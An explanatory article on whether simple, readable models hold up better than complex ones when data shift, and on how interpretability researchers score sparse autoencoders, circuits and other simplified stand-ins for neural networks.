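The guarantee doesn't cover a predictable trend over time. If applicants become riskier every year, next year can't be treated as a random draw from the same collection of years. Andrews and colleagues offer a correction for when the new domain may come from a different source. The researcher chooses a number, Γ, to limit how much more or less likely any data set is under the new source than under the old one. The correction recalculates the interval with the least favourable weights that Γ allows, which widens it. It also replaces n + 1 in the formula with n + Γ², which lowers the guaranteed coverage for the 44 domains from 86% to 81% when Γ is 2. Γ can't be estimated from the data, so the researcher has to justify the choice.

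### A procedure for reporting shifted results

The researcher should first describe the shift concretely, for example as "applicants from regions where the bank has no branches", and say whether it changes the inputs, their relation to repayment, or both. "Robust to shift" is too vague, because a model can stay accurate on a new mix of applicants and still fail when the economy changes. Altering the labels is a poor substitute for either kind of shift, because it leaves the applicants unchanged and counts correct predictions as mistakes.

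The researcher should also choose the shifted data before testing any model on them. Suppose the tree and XGBoost are equally robust, so that each is equally likely to have the smaller drop in performance on any one shift. Someone who tries five independent shifts then has a 97% chance of finding at least one on which the tree has the smaller drop. Any tuning that requires shifted data should use a separate set. ImageNet-C, for example, includes extra corruptions for validation, so researchers can keep the 15 main ones for the final test.

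The report should give the absolute scores of the simple model, the reference model and the baseline on both the unshifted and shifted sets, along with the number of cases in each. Readers can then see whether a model with a small drop in score predicts well or already predicted poorly before the shift.

The researcher should calculate a ratio only after that. The error ratio, calculated on the shifted data, is still the most useful one for a bank deciding whether to replace XGBoost. If the reference model's accuracy clearly fell, the researcher can add a ratio of the two models' drops in accuracy, with an interval that accounts for both test sets. If the fall could be due to chance, the researcher should instead report the two drops in percentage points, without their ratio.

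## Whether simple models lose less when the data change

Simple models sometimes lose much less accuracy than complex ones when the data change, but few studies compare the two directly. In those that do, simple models have the advantage mainly when the new cases have unfamiliar inputs and the simple model's formula suits the problem. There is little evidence that simple models lose less accuracy when the relation between inputs and outcome changes.

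### Arguments on both sides

The main argument for simple models concerns extrapolation, which means predicting for cases unlike any in the training data. A decision tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases in the same leaf, so if a bank's training data only include incomes up to $100,000, its tree treats an applicant who earns $200,000 as if they earned $100,000. A collection of hundreds of trees, such as an XGBoost model, does the same. A linear formula or a smooth curve continues the trend beyond $100,000. This argument favors smooth models rather than readable ones, since a short decision tree is easy to read but extrapolates no better than XGBoost.

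Dimitriadis and colleagues add an argument for additive models. Suppose a bank has had young applicants with high pay, young applicants with large debts, and well-paid applicants with large debts, but never an applicant with all three traits. Each term in an additive model with pair terms uses at most two inputs, so it has relevant training cases even though the full combination is new. A model that uses all three inputs together has no training cases for that combination.

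Both arguments assume that the simple form is still correct for the new cases. If the risk of default rises slowly up to a certain level of debt and then jumps, a smooth curve fitted below that level will be wrong above it.

The main argument against simple models is that they may depend heavily on one input that stops predicting the outcome well. In the American mortgage data, for example, a rule learned in 2006 from the credit score alone would have predicted more than twice the true default rate for low-scoring borrowers in 2010. The model that Lesnik and Schäfer tested also used other inputs and came close to the true rate. But a model with more inputs has more that can fail, and it may be harder to find the one that did.

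### Predicting how people value lotteries

Andrews and colleagues made the most thorough comparison, testing economic models and black boxes on 44 groups of people from 14 experimental studies. The models had to predict the guaranteed payment that a person considers as good as a lottery with two possible prizes.

The two economic models were expected utility theory, with one parameter for how quickly extra money loses its value to a person, and cumulative prospect theory, with four parameters. The black boxes were a random forest and kernel regression, which predicts mostly from similar training cases. Both black boxes used default settings, because tuning them on the training group made them transfer worse.

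When the researchers trained and tested the models within the same group, each black box had a lower error than both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. The differences were modest on average, with prospect theory's error 1.06 times the random forest's and expected utility's 1.21 times.

The ranking of methods changed when the training and test groups differed. The table gives the range containing the middle 90% of the 1,892 transfer errors. It also gives the 95th percentiles of transfer shortfall, which compares each method with the best method trained on the target group, and transfer deterioration, which compares it with the same method trained on that group.

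| Model | Transfer error, middle 90% | Shortfall, 95th percentile | Deterioration, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | $2.56 to $16.41 | 2.14 | 1.30 |
| Prospect theory | $2.46 to $15.99 | 2.62 | 1.82 |
| Random forest | $2.71 to $31.39 | 6.42 | 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | $2.75 to $33.62 | 5.33 | 5.29 |

The lower ends are almost the same, but the upper ends are about twice as high for the black boxes. In one transfer in twenty, the random forest's error was at least 6.4 times what it would have been if the forest had been trained on the target group. For expected utility, the figure is 1.3, so a researcher with a new group would gain little by refitting that model.

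The economic models' advantage comes mostly from avoiding large errors. The random forest beat prospect theory in about 35% of transfers, though rarely by much. In the middle 90% of transfers, its error was between roughly 0.9 and 4.5 times prospect theory's, and in the worst case it was more than 32 times as large. The economic model is therefore more useful to someone who must avoid large errors than to someone who cares about the typical transfer.

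The result held when Andrews and colleagues treated each of the 14 studies as one domain. Training on three groups at once made the random forest's errors much less variable and narrowed the difference, but the black boxes still had larger errors at the upper end.

### New lotteries and new people

Learning quirks of the training group does not seem to be the main reason the black boxes did worse. Andrews and colleagues tested this explanation with a study that had offered people in 30 countries nearly the same 28 lotteries, so the people changed from one domain to the next but the lotteries hardly did. The ranges of transfer error were indistinguishable across all the models. If quirks had been the main cause, the black boxes should have done worse here too.

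They then rearranged the same data so that each domain was one lottery, with answers from people in all 30 countries. A model now had to learn from one lottery and predict the value of another. The economic models outperformed the black boxes by an even larger margin than in the main comparison. The economic models still did better when the models could learn from three or five lotteries.

A small example from the paper shows why. Suppose people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. Expected utility theory and a decision tree can both fit this single observation perfectly. If people elsewhere value the same lottery at $4, both models still predict $3 and are equally wrong. But if the new lottery pays $20 with 10% probability and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11, the tree still predicts $3. Expected utility predicts a little under $11, because its formula calculates a lottery's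 value from the prizes and probabilities.

A change of lotteries is covariate shift, and a change in how people value the same lottery is concept shift. The economic models had a clear advantage under covariate shift and almost none under concept shift.

Another test supports this reading. Andrews and colleagues tried to predict the ratio of the random forest's error to prospect theory's using only facts about the lotteries, not people's answers. Their predictions had 70% less squared error than always predicting the average ratio. The most informative single fact was whether the prizes varied in the training data. In the 129 transfers where every training lottery had the same two prizes, the forest's error averaged 5.47 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.43 times in the other 1,763.

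Prospect theory's advantage comes from a formula that economists designed for choices between lotteries. Its small number of parameters explains less, because with only four it can fit almost as wide a range of patterns in these lotteries as the black boxes can. A bank can't assume that a short decision tree or a generic linear formula would transfer equally well, because neither contains a comparable theory of why people repay loans.

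The result also applies less readily to tables of personal records. In the census comparisons by Liu and colleagues, most of the large accuracy losses occurred because the relation between inputs and outcome changed, and the economic models had no advantage under that kind of shift.

### An additive model against LightGBM

Dimitriadis and colleagues compared LightGBM with their own readable model, an additive model that has a term for every pair of inputs and no built-in theory. They used data sets with numerical inputs and a numerical outcome. For each data set, they removed a connected region from the middle of the data, trained both models on the rest, and tested them on the removed cases.

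A search program looked for regions that were hard to predict. It removed a region, trained a separate learner on the remaining cases, measured how badly that learner predicted the removed ones, and adjusted the region to increase the error. The learner was k-nearest neighbours for 28 data sets and support vector regression, which fits a smooth function, for the other 12. The final comparison used the hardest of these splits.

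This produced splits for 40 data sets, but the main result uses 22. The researchers scored the models by R², where zero is the baseline's score. They left out data sets where both models scored below zero on the shifted data, where both still scored above 0.9, or where neither exceeded 0.5 on ordinary data.

On the 22 data sets, R² fell by an average of 0.30 for the additive model and 0.55 for LightGBM. The difference of 0.247 has a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.49, and its one-tailed p-value was 0.006 in a bootstrap test and 0.023 in a t-test. The additive model's median R² was also higher, at 0.89 on ordinary data and 0.63 on shifted data, compared with 0.87 and 0.48 for LightGBM.

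These examples show large differences between data sets that are not visible in the averages. The last example is one of the 18 data sets that the main result leaves out.

| Data set | Additive model, ordinary | LightGBM, ordinary | Additive model, shifted | LightGBM, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.904 | −0.275 |
| Concrete strength | 0.934 | 0.909 | 0.750 | 0.478 |
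| Houses | 0.810 | 0.839 | 0.568 | 0.573 |
| Bias-correction | 0.924 | 0.933 | 0.111 | 0.748 |
| Laptop prices | 0.666 | 0.646 | −0.012 | −2.356 |
| Cpu-act (left out) | 0.985 | 0.984 | −111.1 | −5.7 |

The laptop prices data set shows the largest difference in the additive model's favour. The paper's rule should have excluded it, because both models scored below zero on the shifted data. Without it, the average difference falls from 0.247 to 0.16. The additive model still had the smaller drop on 17 of the remaining 21 data sets, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on this data set.

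The exclusions matter more. They make sense because comparing two failed models means little, but a bank would also want to know how badly a model can fail. On cpu-act, the additive model's squared error was 112 times that of predicting the average, and on cpu-small, a related data set, it was 233 times. LightGBM's squared error was about 6 to 7 times the same baseline on both. Over all 40 data sets, the additive model had the smaller drop on 24, which could easily be due to chance.

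The learner used to make the splits may also have affected the result. Both k-nearest neighbours and LightGBM predict from averages of nearby training cases, so a gap in the training data that causes large errors for one will probably be hard for the other. Dimitriadis and colleagues preferred k-nearest neighbours because they expected it to bias the comparison least. However, among the 22 data sets, the additive model's average advantage was 0.31 on the 16 splits made with k-nearest neighbours and only 0.07 on the six made with support vector regression. Its two extreme failures were also on splits made with support vector regression. Six data sets are too few to be sure, but a smooth model may well look more robust when the splits were designed to be hard for a learner that isn't smooth.

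The study tests only gaps in the inputs and leaves their relation to the outcome unchanged. Its results are consistent with the lottery experiments on covariate shift, but they provide no evidence about concept shift. The study compares the additive model only with LightGBM, so it doesn't show how the additive model would compare with a neural network or a tabular foundation model.

### Which readable methods hold up

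A bank that has decided to use a readable model still has to choose one. Billa and colleagues tested nine of their readable methods on 137 data sets with a numerical outcome and the other seven on 79 data sets with two possible outcomes. They ran each test with and without a shift.

For numerical outcomes, they created a shift by withholding a quarter of the outcome's range from training. For example, a model might learn from the cheapest three quarters of houses and then predict the prices of the most expensive quarter. They repeated this for each quarter. For binary outcomes, they changed the share of positive cases in the test set by up to a factor of two, where possible making the more common outcome in training the rarer one in the test set. They didn't retune the models for the shifted data.

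With numerical outcomes, the same three methods led on ordinary and shifted data:

- the EBM;
- symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula;
- IGANN, an additive model whose curves come from small neural networks.

Decision trees fell in the ranking, as did polynomial regression, which adds powers and products of the inputs to a linear formula. The lasso was more stable. The fall of the decision trees fits the extrapolation argument, because a tree trained only on cheaper houses can't predict a price above the highest one in its training data. The fall of polynomial regression suggests that a formula can also extrapolate badly if it is too flexible.

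When the outcome had only two possible values, the methods' rankings overlapped too much to show a clear order on either kind of data. Billa and colleagues recommend training and testing several models in that case. Most lending decisions have two possible outcomes, so the bank can't rely on the order found for numerical outcomes.

These results are ranks, which are hard to convert into a loss of accuracy. A method can keep its rank while its error triples if the other methods do equally badly. The study also had no complex reference model, so it can't show whether any readable method lost less than XGBoost would have. Withholding cases by their outcome is also unlike most real shifts. For example, a bank gets new kinds of applicants, but it doesn't select them by whether they later repay.

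### Benchmarks of complex models

Larger benchmarks of natural shifts have mostly left out readable models. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, compared 19 methods on 15 binary classification tasks, such as predicting hospital readmission for patients admitted from a different source than those in the training data. The methods were boosted trees, neural networks and training techniques for robustness, with no linear or additive models.

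Methods that were more accurate on ordinary data also tended to be more accurate on shifted data, with a correlation of 0.81. Some robustness techniques reduced the drop in accuracy under shift but also lowered accuracy on ordinary data, and no method consistently beat the standard ones. If simple models follow the same pattern, one that is slightly less accurate than XGBoost on ordinary data will usually still be slightly less accurate after a shift. But the correlation pools all tasks and methods, and much of it may reflect differences between easy and hard tasks, so it is weak evidence about how any two models compare on the same task.

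One task splits the home-loan applications by an outside estimate of each applicant's risk. Under this shift, the accuracy of the best boosted-tree model fell by 22.6 percentage points, almost ten times the 2.3-point gap between XGBoost and the plain decision tree on ordinary data. For a bank facing such a shift, the choice between the two models could matter much less than whether to use either without retraining.

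*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on three of these tasks, including the one on home loans. The loss in AUC ranged from 0.003 to 0.060, depending on the type of shift. Models that did better on ordinary data again tended to do better on shifted data, and training on real rather than artificial tables didn't reduce the loss.

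These losses are much smaller than the 22.6-point loss of accuracy, perhaps because AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off between good and bad risks. The share of applicants who repay differs greatly between the two groups of home-loan applications, which can make a fixed cut-off useless while hardly changing the AUC. If this is the main reason accuracy fell so much more than AUC, the bank could recover much of the lost accuracy by moving the cut-off, whichever model it uses.

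The study's home-loan test set for ordinary data has only 278 applications, so each AUC has a standard error of about 0.03, as large as many of the differences between models. Loza and colleagues state that every model lost performance under shift, but their breakdown by type of training data includes models that improved slightly. They tested no readable models, so their results don't show whether foundation models lose more or less performance than simple ones.

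### Equal test scores, different results under shift

Models that score almost the same on ordinary data can behave very differently on shifted data. Researchers call a problem underspecified if the training data and the usual test can't distinguish between models that would behave differently in use. In the lottery example, expected utility theory and a decision tree fit the single observation equally well, and the difference between them showed only on a new lottery.

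In the data sets of Dimitriadis and colleagues, the simpler model sometimes lost less than the complex one after the shift and sometimes lost more. On Treasury, the additive model and LightGBM had R² scores within 0.003 of each other, so retained performance was 1.00. After the shift, the additive model still predicted well, while LightGBM did worse than predicting the average outcome. On cpu-act, the scores were within 0.001 and retained performance was again 1.00, but the additive model failed far more severely than LightGBM after the shift. A user could not have predicted from the ordinary scores which of these outcomes to expect.

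Billa and colleagues tried to predict the difference in performance between pairs of readable methods from properties of the data, such as the number of inputs and how close the relation is to a straight line. For numerical outcomes, this worked reasonably well on ordinary data but less well on shifted data, especially when predicting whether a linear or an additive method would do better.

A bank therefore has to test for the shift it expects. It could hold out its most recent year of applications, or those from a region where it began lending recently, and compare the tree with XGBoost on them. It can also check how many new applicants fall outside the range of the old data. With an additive model, it can plot the number of past applicants beneath each curve, as Dimitriadis and colleagues do, and see which predictions rest on few or no cases. A loan officer might then reject an implausible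 bend in a curve before the bank uses the model. The plot can't show whether the risk at a given income has changed, and the bank will discover that only when it has new repayment records.

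## Measuring simplified stand-ins for neural networks

A bank can replace XGBoost with a decision tree, but no readable model can do what a large language model does. Researchers who want to understand such a network usually simplify one part of it, leave the rest unchanged, and measure how much of the original performance remains. They want to know how well the simple part imitates the part it replaced, and don't plan to use the simplified network. Their scores depend heavily on how they set up the comparison.

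### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. Most language models are transformers, networks whose layers successively update a list of numbers for each token. These numbers are the model's activations, and a single one rarely matches a concept a person could name.

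A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites the activations in a form that should be easier to read. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) gives the standard definition. If x is the list of activations for one token, the autoencoder computes

z = σ(W₁x + b₁), then x̂ = W₂z + b₂

The list z is at least as long as x, but nearly all of its entries are zero. The second step uses the few non-zero entries to produce x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises non-zero entries in z. Researchers hope that each entry, or feature, will then stand for one recognisable concept, such as a particular language or profession.

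A circuit is a subset of a network's components that supposedly carries out one task, such as closing a quotation with the matching quotation mark. Researchers test a circuit by disabling the other components and checking whether the network can still do the task.

### Loss recovered

To score a sparse autoencoder, researchers run the language model three times on the same text. They run it unchanged, then with the reconstruction x̂ in place of the activations at one layer, and finally with those activations removed. The share of loss recovered is

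loss recovered = (loss with the part removed − loss with the stand-in) / (loss with the part removed − original loss)

A score of 1 means the stand-in does no damage, and 0 means it does as much damage as removing the part. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) credits the measure to Bricken and colleagues (2023) and defines removal as setting the activations to zero. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same definition.

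Other ways of removing the activations, such as replacing them with their average over many texts, usually do less damage than setting them to zero. Suppose a language model's loss rises from 3.0 to 3.2 with the stand-in, to 5.0 with the average, and to 10.0 with zeros.

| Loss with the part removed | Calculation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | (10.0 − 3.2) / (10.0 − 3.0) | 0.97 |
| 5.0 | (5.0 − 3.2) / (5.0 − 3.0) | 0.90 |

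The stand-in is the same in both rows. It adds 0.2 to the loss, so the model typically gives the correct next token a probability about 18% lower than before (e^−0.2 ≈ 0.82). But the share of loss it fails to recover is 3% in one row and 10% in the other.

This is the formula for completeness, with the original network replacing the ideal predictor and the damaged network replacing the baseline. A damaged network can be such a weak baseline that almost any sensible stand-in looks good against it. A loss of 10, for example, is what a model would get by spreading its probability evenly over about 22,000 tokens, and a model using only each token's overall frequency would do better.

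The score also depends on the test text. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* uses 1,000 passages of 128 tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, uses 3,200 passages of the same length from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. *SAEBench* also leaves out special tokens, such as the one that marks the start of a text, because some autoencoders never saw them in training. Scores of 0.97 from one set-up and 0.95 from the other therefore don't show which autoencoder is better. The rise in loss itself, here 0.2, doesn't depend on the method of removal, so researchers should report it next to the ratio.

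### High scores without readable features

A stand-in can recover all of the loss without simplifying anything. For comparison, *SAEBench* includes principal component analysis, which describes the activations by the directions in which they vary most. If it keeps every direction, it rebuilds the activations perfectly and recovers 100% of the loss, but it needs about as many non-zero numbers per token as there were activations. Researchers therefore report loss recovered together with L0, the average number of features active per token.

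Even a good score at a low L0 is weak evidence that the features mean anything. This is hard to check on a real language model because nobody knows its true features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial data whose true features are known, and compares five kinds of sparse autoencoder with between 15 and 45 features active at once. The "Matryoshka" kind, whose first few features have to give a rough reconstruction on their own, matched the true features best but reconstructed the data poorly. According to the paper, Matryoshka autoencoders show the same pattern on real language models in *SAEBench*. A researcher who chose an autoencoder by reconstruction alone would probably have passed over the one whose features best matched the true ones.

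*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which part of the network stays at or near its random starting values. When the whole encoder or the whole decoder was frozen at those values, replacing the language model's activations with the autoencoder's output gave a loss only modestly worse than with a fully trained autoencoder. A third version, whose decoder directions could move slightly from their random values, closely matched the fully trained autoencoders and sometimes beat them.

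The same paper reports results for probes, simple classifiers that predict an attribute of the text from a few features. With five features per probe, the partly random versions did only 3–8% worse. Each version still learned something, because training could adjust whatever wasn't frozen. But if nearly random directions can produce the same loss as trained ones, a low loss isn't evidence that training found meaningful directions.

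### Circuit scores and the method of removal

Whether a circuit appears successful can depend on the method of removal. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-tested several published circuits, including the most studied one, which Kevin Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. This circuit completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the answer is Mary.

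Faithfulness here means how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's performance. The score uses logits, the raw scores that the model gives to tokens before converting them to probabilities:

faithfulness = (correct name's logit − wrong name's logit, circuit only) / (the same difference in the full model)

This is a form of retained performance. It is 0% if the circuit scores both names equally, negative if it scores the wrong name higher, and above 100% if it scores the right name higher by a wider margin than the full model does.

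Wang and colleagues reported 87% after replacing the output of each component outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences about three different people, treating each word position separately. Miller and colleagues varied these choices.

| Change in method | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Cut connections between components instead of replacing whole components | Much higher |
| Use activations from another sentence instead of an average | Lower |
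| Remove components at every word position alike | Lower |
| Average over more sentences to get the replacement values | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average the percentages | Much higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Cutting connections at specific word positions, the method that best fits the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it, gave a median well above 100%. That isn't better than 87%, because a faithful circuit should reproduce the full model's preference without exaggerating it.

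The last row of the table changes only how the percentage is calculated. Suppose the full model scores the correct name 4 points above the wrong one in one sentence and 1 point above it in another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 1.5. Dividing the average margins gives 2.25 / 2.5, or 90%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 150%, gives 112.5%. A percentage can become very large when the full model scores the two names almost equally, and Miller and colleagues found some in the tens of thousands. The percentages also varied widely between sentences in general, so a circuit with a good average could still poorly describe how the model handles many of them.

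A tiny transformer with a known algorithm shows why the method of disabling a connection matters. Researchers compiled it from a short program instead of training it. At each position in a text, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each character. If researchers replace its signal with the signal from another text, the output doesn't change, because the positions are the same in every text. By this test, the connection isn't part of the circuit. If they set the signal to zero instead, the model loses the position information and fails, so the connection counts as part of the circuit.

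Both answers are correct, but for different tasks. Setting the signal to zero tests everything the model needs, including knowledge that stays the same from text to text, while using another text's signal tests only the part of the computation that depends on the characters. In an earlier comparison that searched for circuits with one removal method and judged the results by the other, three automatic search methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same removal method for both steps, all three found the correct circuit.

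Researchers therefore have to say which task a circuit is supposed to perform before its score has a definite meaning. They can keep the information the sentences have in common if they only want to know how GPT-2 picks Mary over John, but not if they also want to know how it recognises that a name should come next.

### Networks built to have readable circuits

A stand-in may also work differently from the part it replaces. In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that traces circuits through a replacement for part of a language model. The replacement is made of features like those of a sparse autoencoder, but each one helps predict the output of later layers.

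In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) credit this method with finding circuits for many behaviours in commercial models. But they note that it doesn't fully explain what determines which earlier tokens the model attends to, and that the connections between features are so noisy that researchers have to trace a separate circuit for each prompt. They also warn that such circuits may partly reflect the replacement's design rather than the original model.

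Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained small language models whose own connections are few enough to read. Each connection has a weight, a number that determines its strength, and after each training step the researchers set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether a single or a double quotation mark should end a string.

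For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. They replaced the activations of all other components with their averages. This method reverses the usual comparison by fixing performance and measuring the size of the readable part. At any given loss, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (an ordinary one with few zero weights) that predicted code equally well overall. When the researchers instead removed the small circuit and kept everything else, performance on the task collapsed.

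One circuit picks the quotation mark that ends a string. It has 12 parts and 9 connections, few enough to describe in full. An early layer detects quotation marks and records whether each is single or double. Later, an attention head, a component that copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, finds the opening mark and copies its type.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. So although the comparison held predictive performance equal, a developer with a fixed amount of computing power would get a much weaker model by choosing a sparse one. Making a model sparser without making it larger lowered its performance, while adding weights and keeping the number of non-zero ones constant improved both performance and readability. Gao and colleagues nevertheless think such models are unlikely ever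 to match the best dense ones. They hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

Their circuit scores also depend on how they adjusted outputs and replaced removed activations. Before measuring the loss, they rescaled and shifted each circuit's output to fit the task, and they say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. They also acknowledge that replacing activations with averages is an easier test than causal scrubbing, which replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with values that occur in ordinary text. But swapping activations between paired prompts would have missed parts of some circuits. In one task, both prompts in each pair used the same variable name, so a swap would have left the name intact and hidden the components that copy it.

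A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that people can explain a substantial fraction of the individual non-zero weights in sparse models, far more than in dense ones. The paper counts the zero weights as explainable too, since they need no explanation, and concludes that a large fraction of all weights is explainable. But if 999 weights in a thousand are zero, 99.9% count as explained before anyone examines the model. The explainable fraction of the non-zero weights is therefore more informative.

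### Fidelity on new data

A stand-in that imitates a network well on familiar inputs may imitate it poorly on unfamiliar ones. Fidelity is measured against the network's outputs, not the true outcomes, so concept shift alone can't affect it, but covariate shift can greatly reduce it.

*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives an example with two perfectly correlated inputs. Suppose that in a bank's old records, every applicant had either both a high income and high savings or neither. A black box that approves people with high savings and a stand-in that approves people with high incomes agree on all of these applicants. If half of next year's applicants have high incomes and half have high savings, but income and savings are unrelated, the two models will agree on only 50% of them.

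Lakkaraju and colleagues try to prevent this by fitting the stand-in to a range of possible shifts at once. For each case, an algorithm looks for a small change in a few inputs that makes the stand-in and the black box disagree as much as possible. The stand-in, which can be a linear formula or a set of rules, then learns to reduce the average of these worst disagreements:

minimise the average over cases x of the largest value of loss(E(x + d), B(x + d)) over all permitted changes d

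Here E is the stand-in, B is the black box, and the loss measures how far apart their outputs are. If the average worst disagreement is at most ε, their outputs must also change by similar amounts when a single input changes. Suppose both predict a percentage risk of default and ε is 3 points. On average, their predictions differ by at most 3 points before an applicant's income changes and by at most 3 points afterwards, so the changes in their predictions can differ by at most 6 points on average. The stand-in in the example above would violate this, since its output changes with income and the black box's doesn't.

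The researchers tested the method on health, criminal justice and education records in which the shifted cases came from a different group, such as patients in another county. They report that its explanations lost substantially less faithfulness under these shifts than those of LIME and two other methods, and were at least as faithful on the original data. The guarantee covers only shifts of the size and kind that the researchers allow for in advance, and the method must query the black box on inputs that may never have occurred.

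In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues looked for the same problem inside transformers. They trained small models to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten levels deep. In an attention head, each token has a "query" and a "key", two lists of numbers that determine which earlier tokens it attends to. They simplified these lists in the second layer, either by keeping only the few directions in which they vary most or by sorting them into clusters.

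With only four directions left, the simplified model matched the original's predictions almost 100% of the time on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original still predicted almost perfectly, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone using the simplified model to forecast the original's behaviour would have expected failures that didn't happen.

A different simplification had the opposite fault, because it would have made the original look more reliable than it was. The researchers forced the head to put all its attention on the highest-scoring token. This version imitated the original well on every test except strings nested more deeply than those in training, where it was slightly more accurate than the original.

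Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplified lists kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, and lost finer details that mattered only for new patterns. They chose the directions and clusters from 1,000 training strings, so including unusual strings might have helped.

The problem also appeared in larger models that predicted the next character of computer code. These models were trained on Java, and their simplified versions matched them less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head cut agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in another language. But there was no clear gap on more deeply nested Java code, so the effect depends on the task as well as the shift. All these models were small, and the researchers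 simplified one component at a time.

Sparse autoencoders may have a similar weakness, because they also learn from a particular collection of text. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a 2024 case in which researchers used chat conversations to identify a feature for refusing requests. The feature did not carry over when the same language model processed ordinary web text. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and made research on them a lower priority.

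### Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs

Researchers who understand a network should be able to predict how it will behave on inputs they haven't tried. Gao and colleagues made such predictions for one of their sparse models, which had to decide whether a list in Python code should end with one closing bracket or two. The model's circuit for this task detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the text so far, and chooses two closing brackets if the average exceeds a threshold.

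Because the circuit uses an average, an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the list should raise that average too far, and a very long list should dilute it. As predicted, the comment made the model close a simple list with two brackets, and long nested lists made it use only one. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, even though the researchers had found the weakness by studying a sparse model. But this was one of only three circuits they examined by hand. They chose those circuits for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day's work.

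Li, Kaufmann and colleagues found in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) that a pattern inside a network can predict its behaviour without causing it. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted the training data equally well, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and the other also requiring proper nesting. The rules give different answers on strings such as "())(", which the researchers kept for the final test. Every model was at least 99% accurate on ordinary data, but on the new strings some followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule.

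The researchers then looked at each model's attention on ordinary strings only. Some attention heads distinguished positions where more brackets had closed than opened from other positions. Models with such a head were much more likely to follow the nesting rule on the new strings.

To test whether these heads caused the behaviour, Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier symbols. Models with a head that had consistently picked out the faulty positions then followed the nesting rule less often, as expected if these heads caused the behaviour. A more common type of head changed its preference according to the end of the string. Models with this type followed the nesting rule more often once the researchers had removed its attention pattern, so the pattern had worked against the rule even though it predicted that models would follow it. In a second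 experiment, with 79 models that turned English statements into questions, removing the predictive pattern left the behaviour essentially unchanged.

The bracket experiment also shows a weakness in removal tests on ordinary data. Spreading the attention evenly lowered accuracy on that data by only 0.6% on average, so a simplified network with even attention would have a retained performance of about 0.99. The same change had large effects on the new strings, and these were only weakly correlated (0.24) with its effects on ordinary data. Li and colleagues suggest that the models contain backup mechanisms that make up for the loss on familiar strings but are unreliable on new ones.

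The researchers could discover which patterns went with which rule because they had trained hundreds of models on problems with known rules. Someone who wants to predict the behaviour of one large language model usually has no such collection, and may not know which rules to look for.

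## What a performance ratio does not show about interpretability

Performance ratios depend on models' predictions, but people understand a model by reading how it is written. If a short decision tree and a neural network gave the same answer for every loan applicant, they would have the same retained performance, error ratio and completeness, even though a loan officer could follow only the tree. This is one of several objections to measuring interpretability with a performance ratio, some of which also matter to a bank that only wants to know how much accuracy it would lose by using a simple model.

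### Readability is assumed

A performance ratio can rank models in the opposite order to their readability. A model that predicts repayment for every applicant could hardly be easier to read, and Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, calls functions that always give the same answer "maximally interpretable". But its retention above the baseline is 0, while an unreadable network that predicts as well as XGBoost gets a 1.

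The usual reply is that the ratio measures how much accuracy is lost by using a simpler model. A bank that wants its officers to understand each decision needs to know how much accuracy it would lose by using a tree, and that loss is the same however well the officers understand the tree. The reply also covers the model that always predicts repayment, which is very easy to read but loses a lot of accuracy.

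This is a good reply if someone has checked that the officers can follow the tree. Otherwise the bank knows how much accuracy it would lose but not whether it would gain anything in return.

### What people can do with simple models

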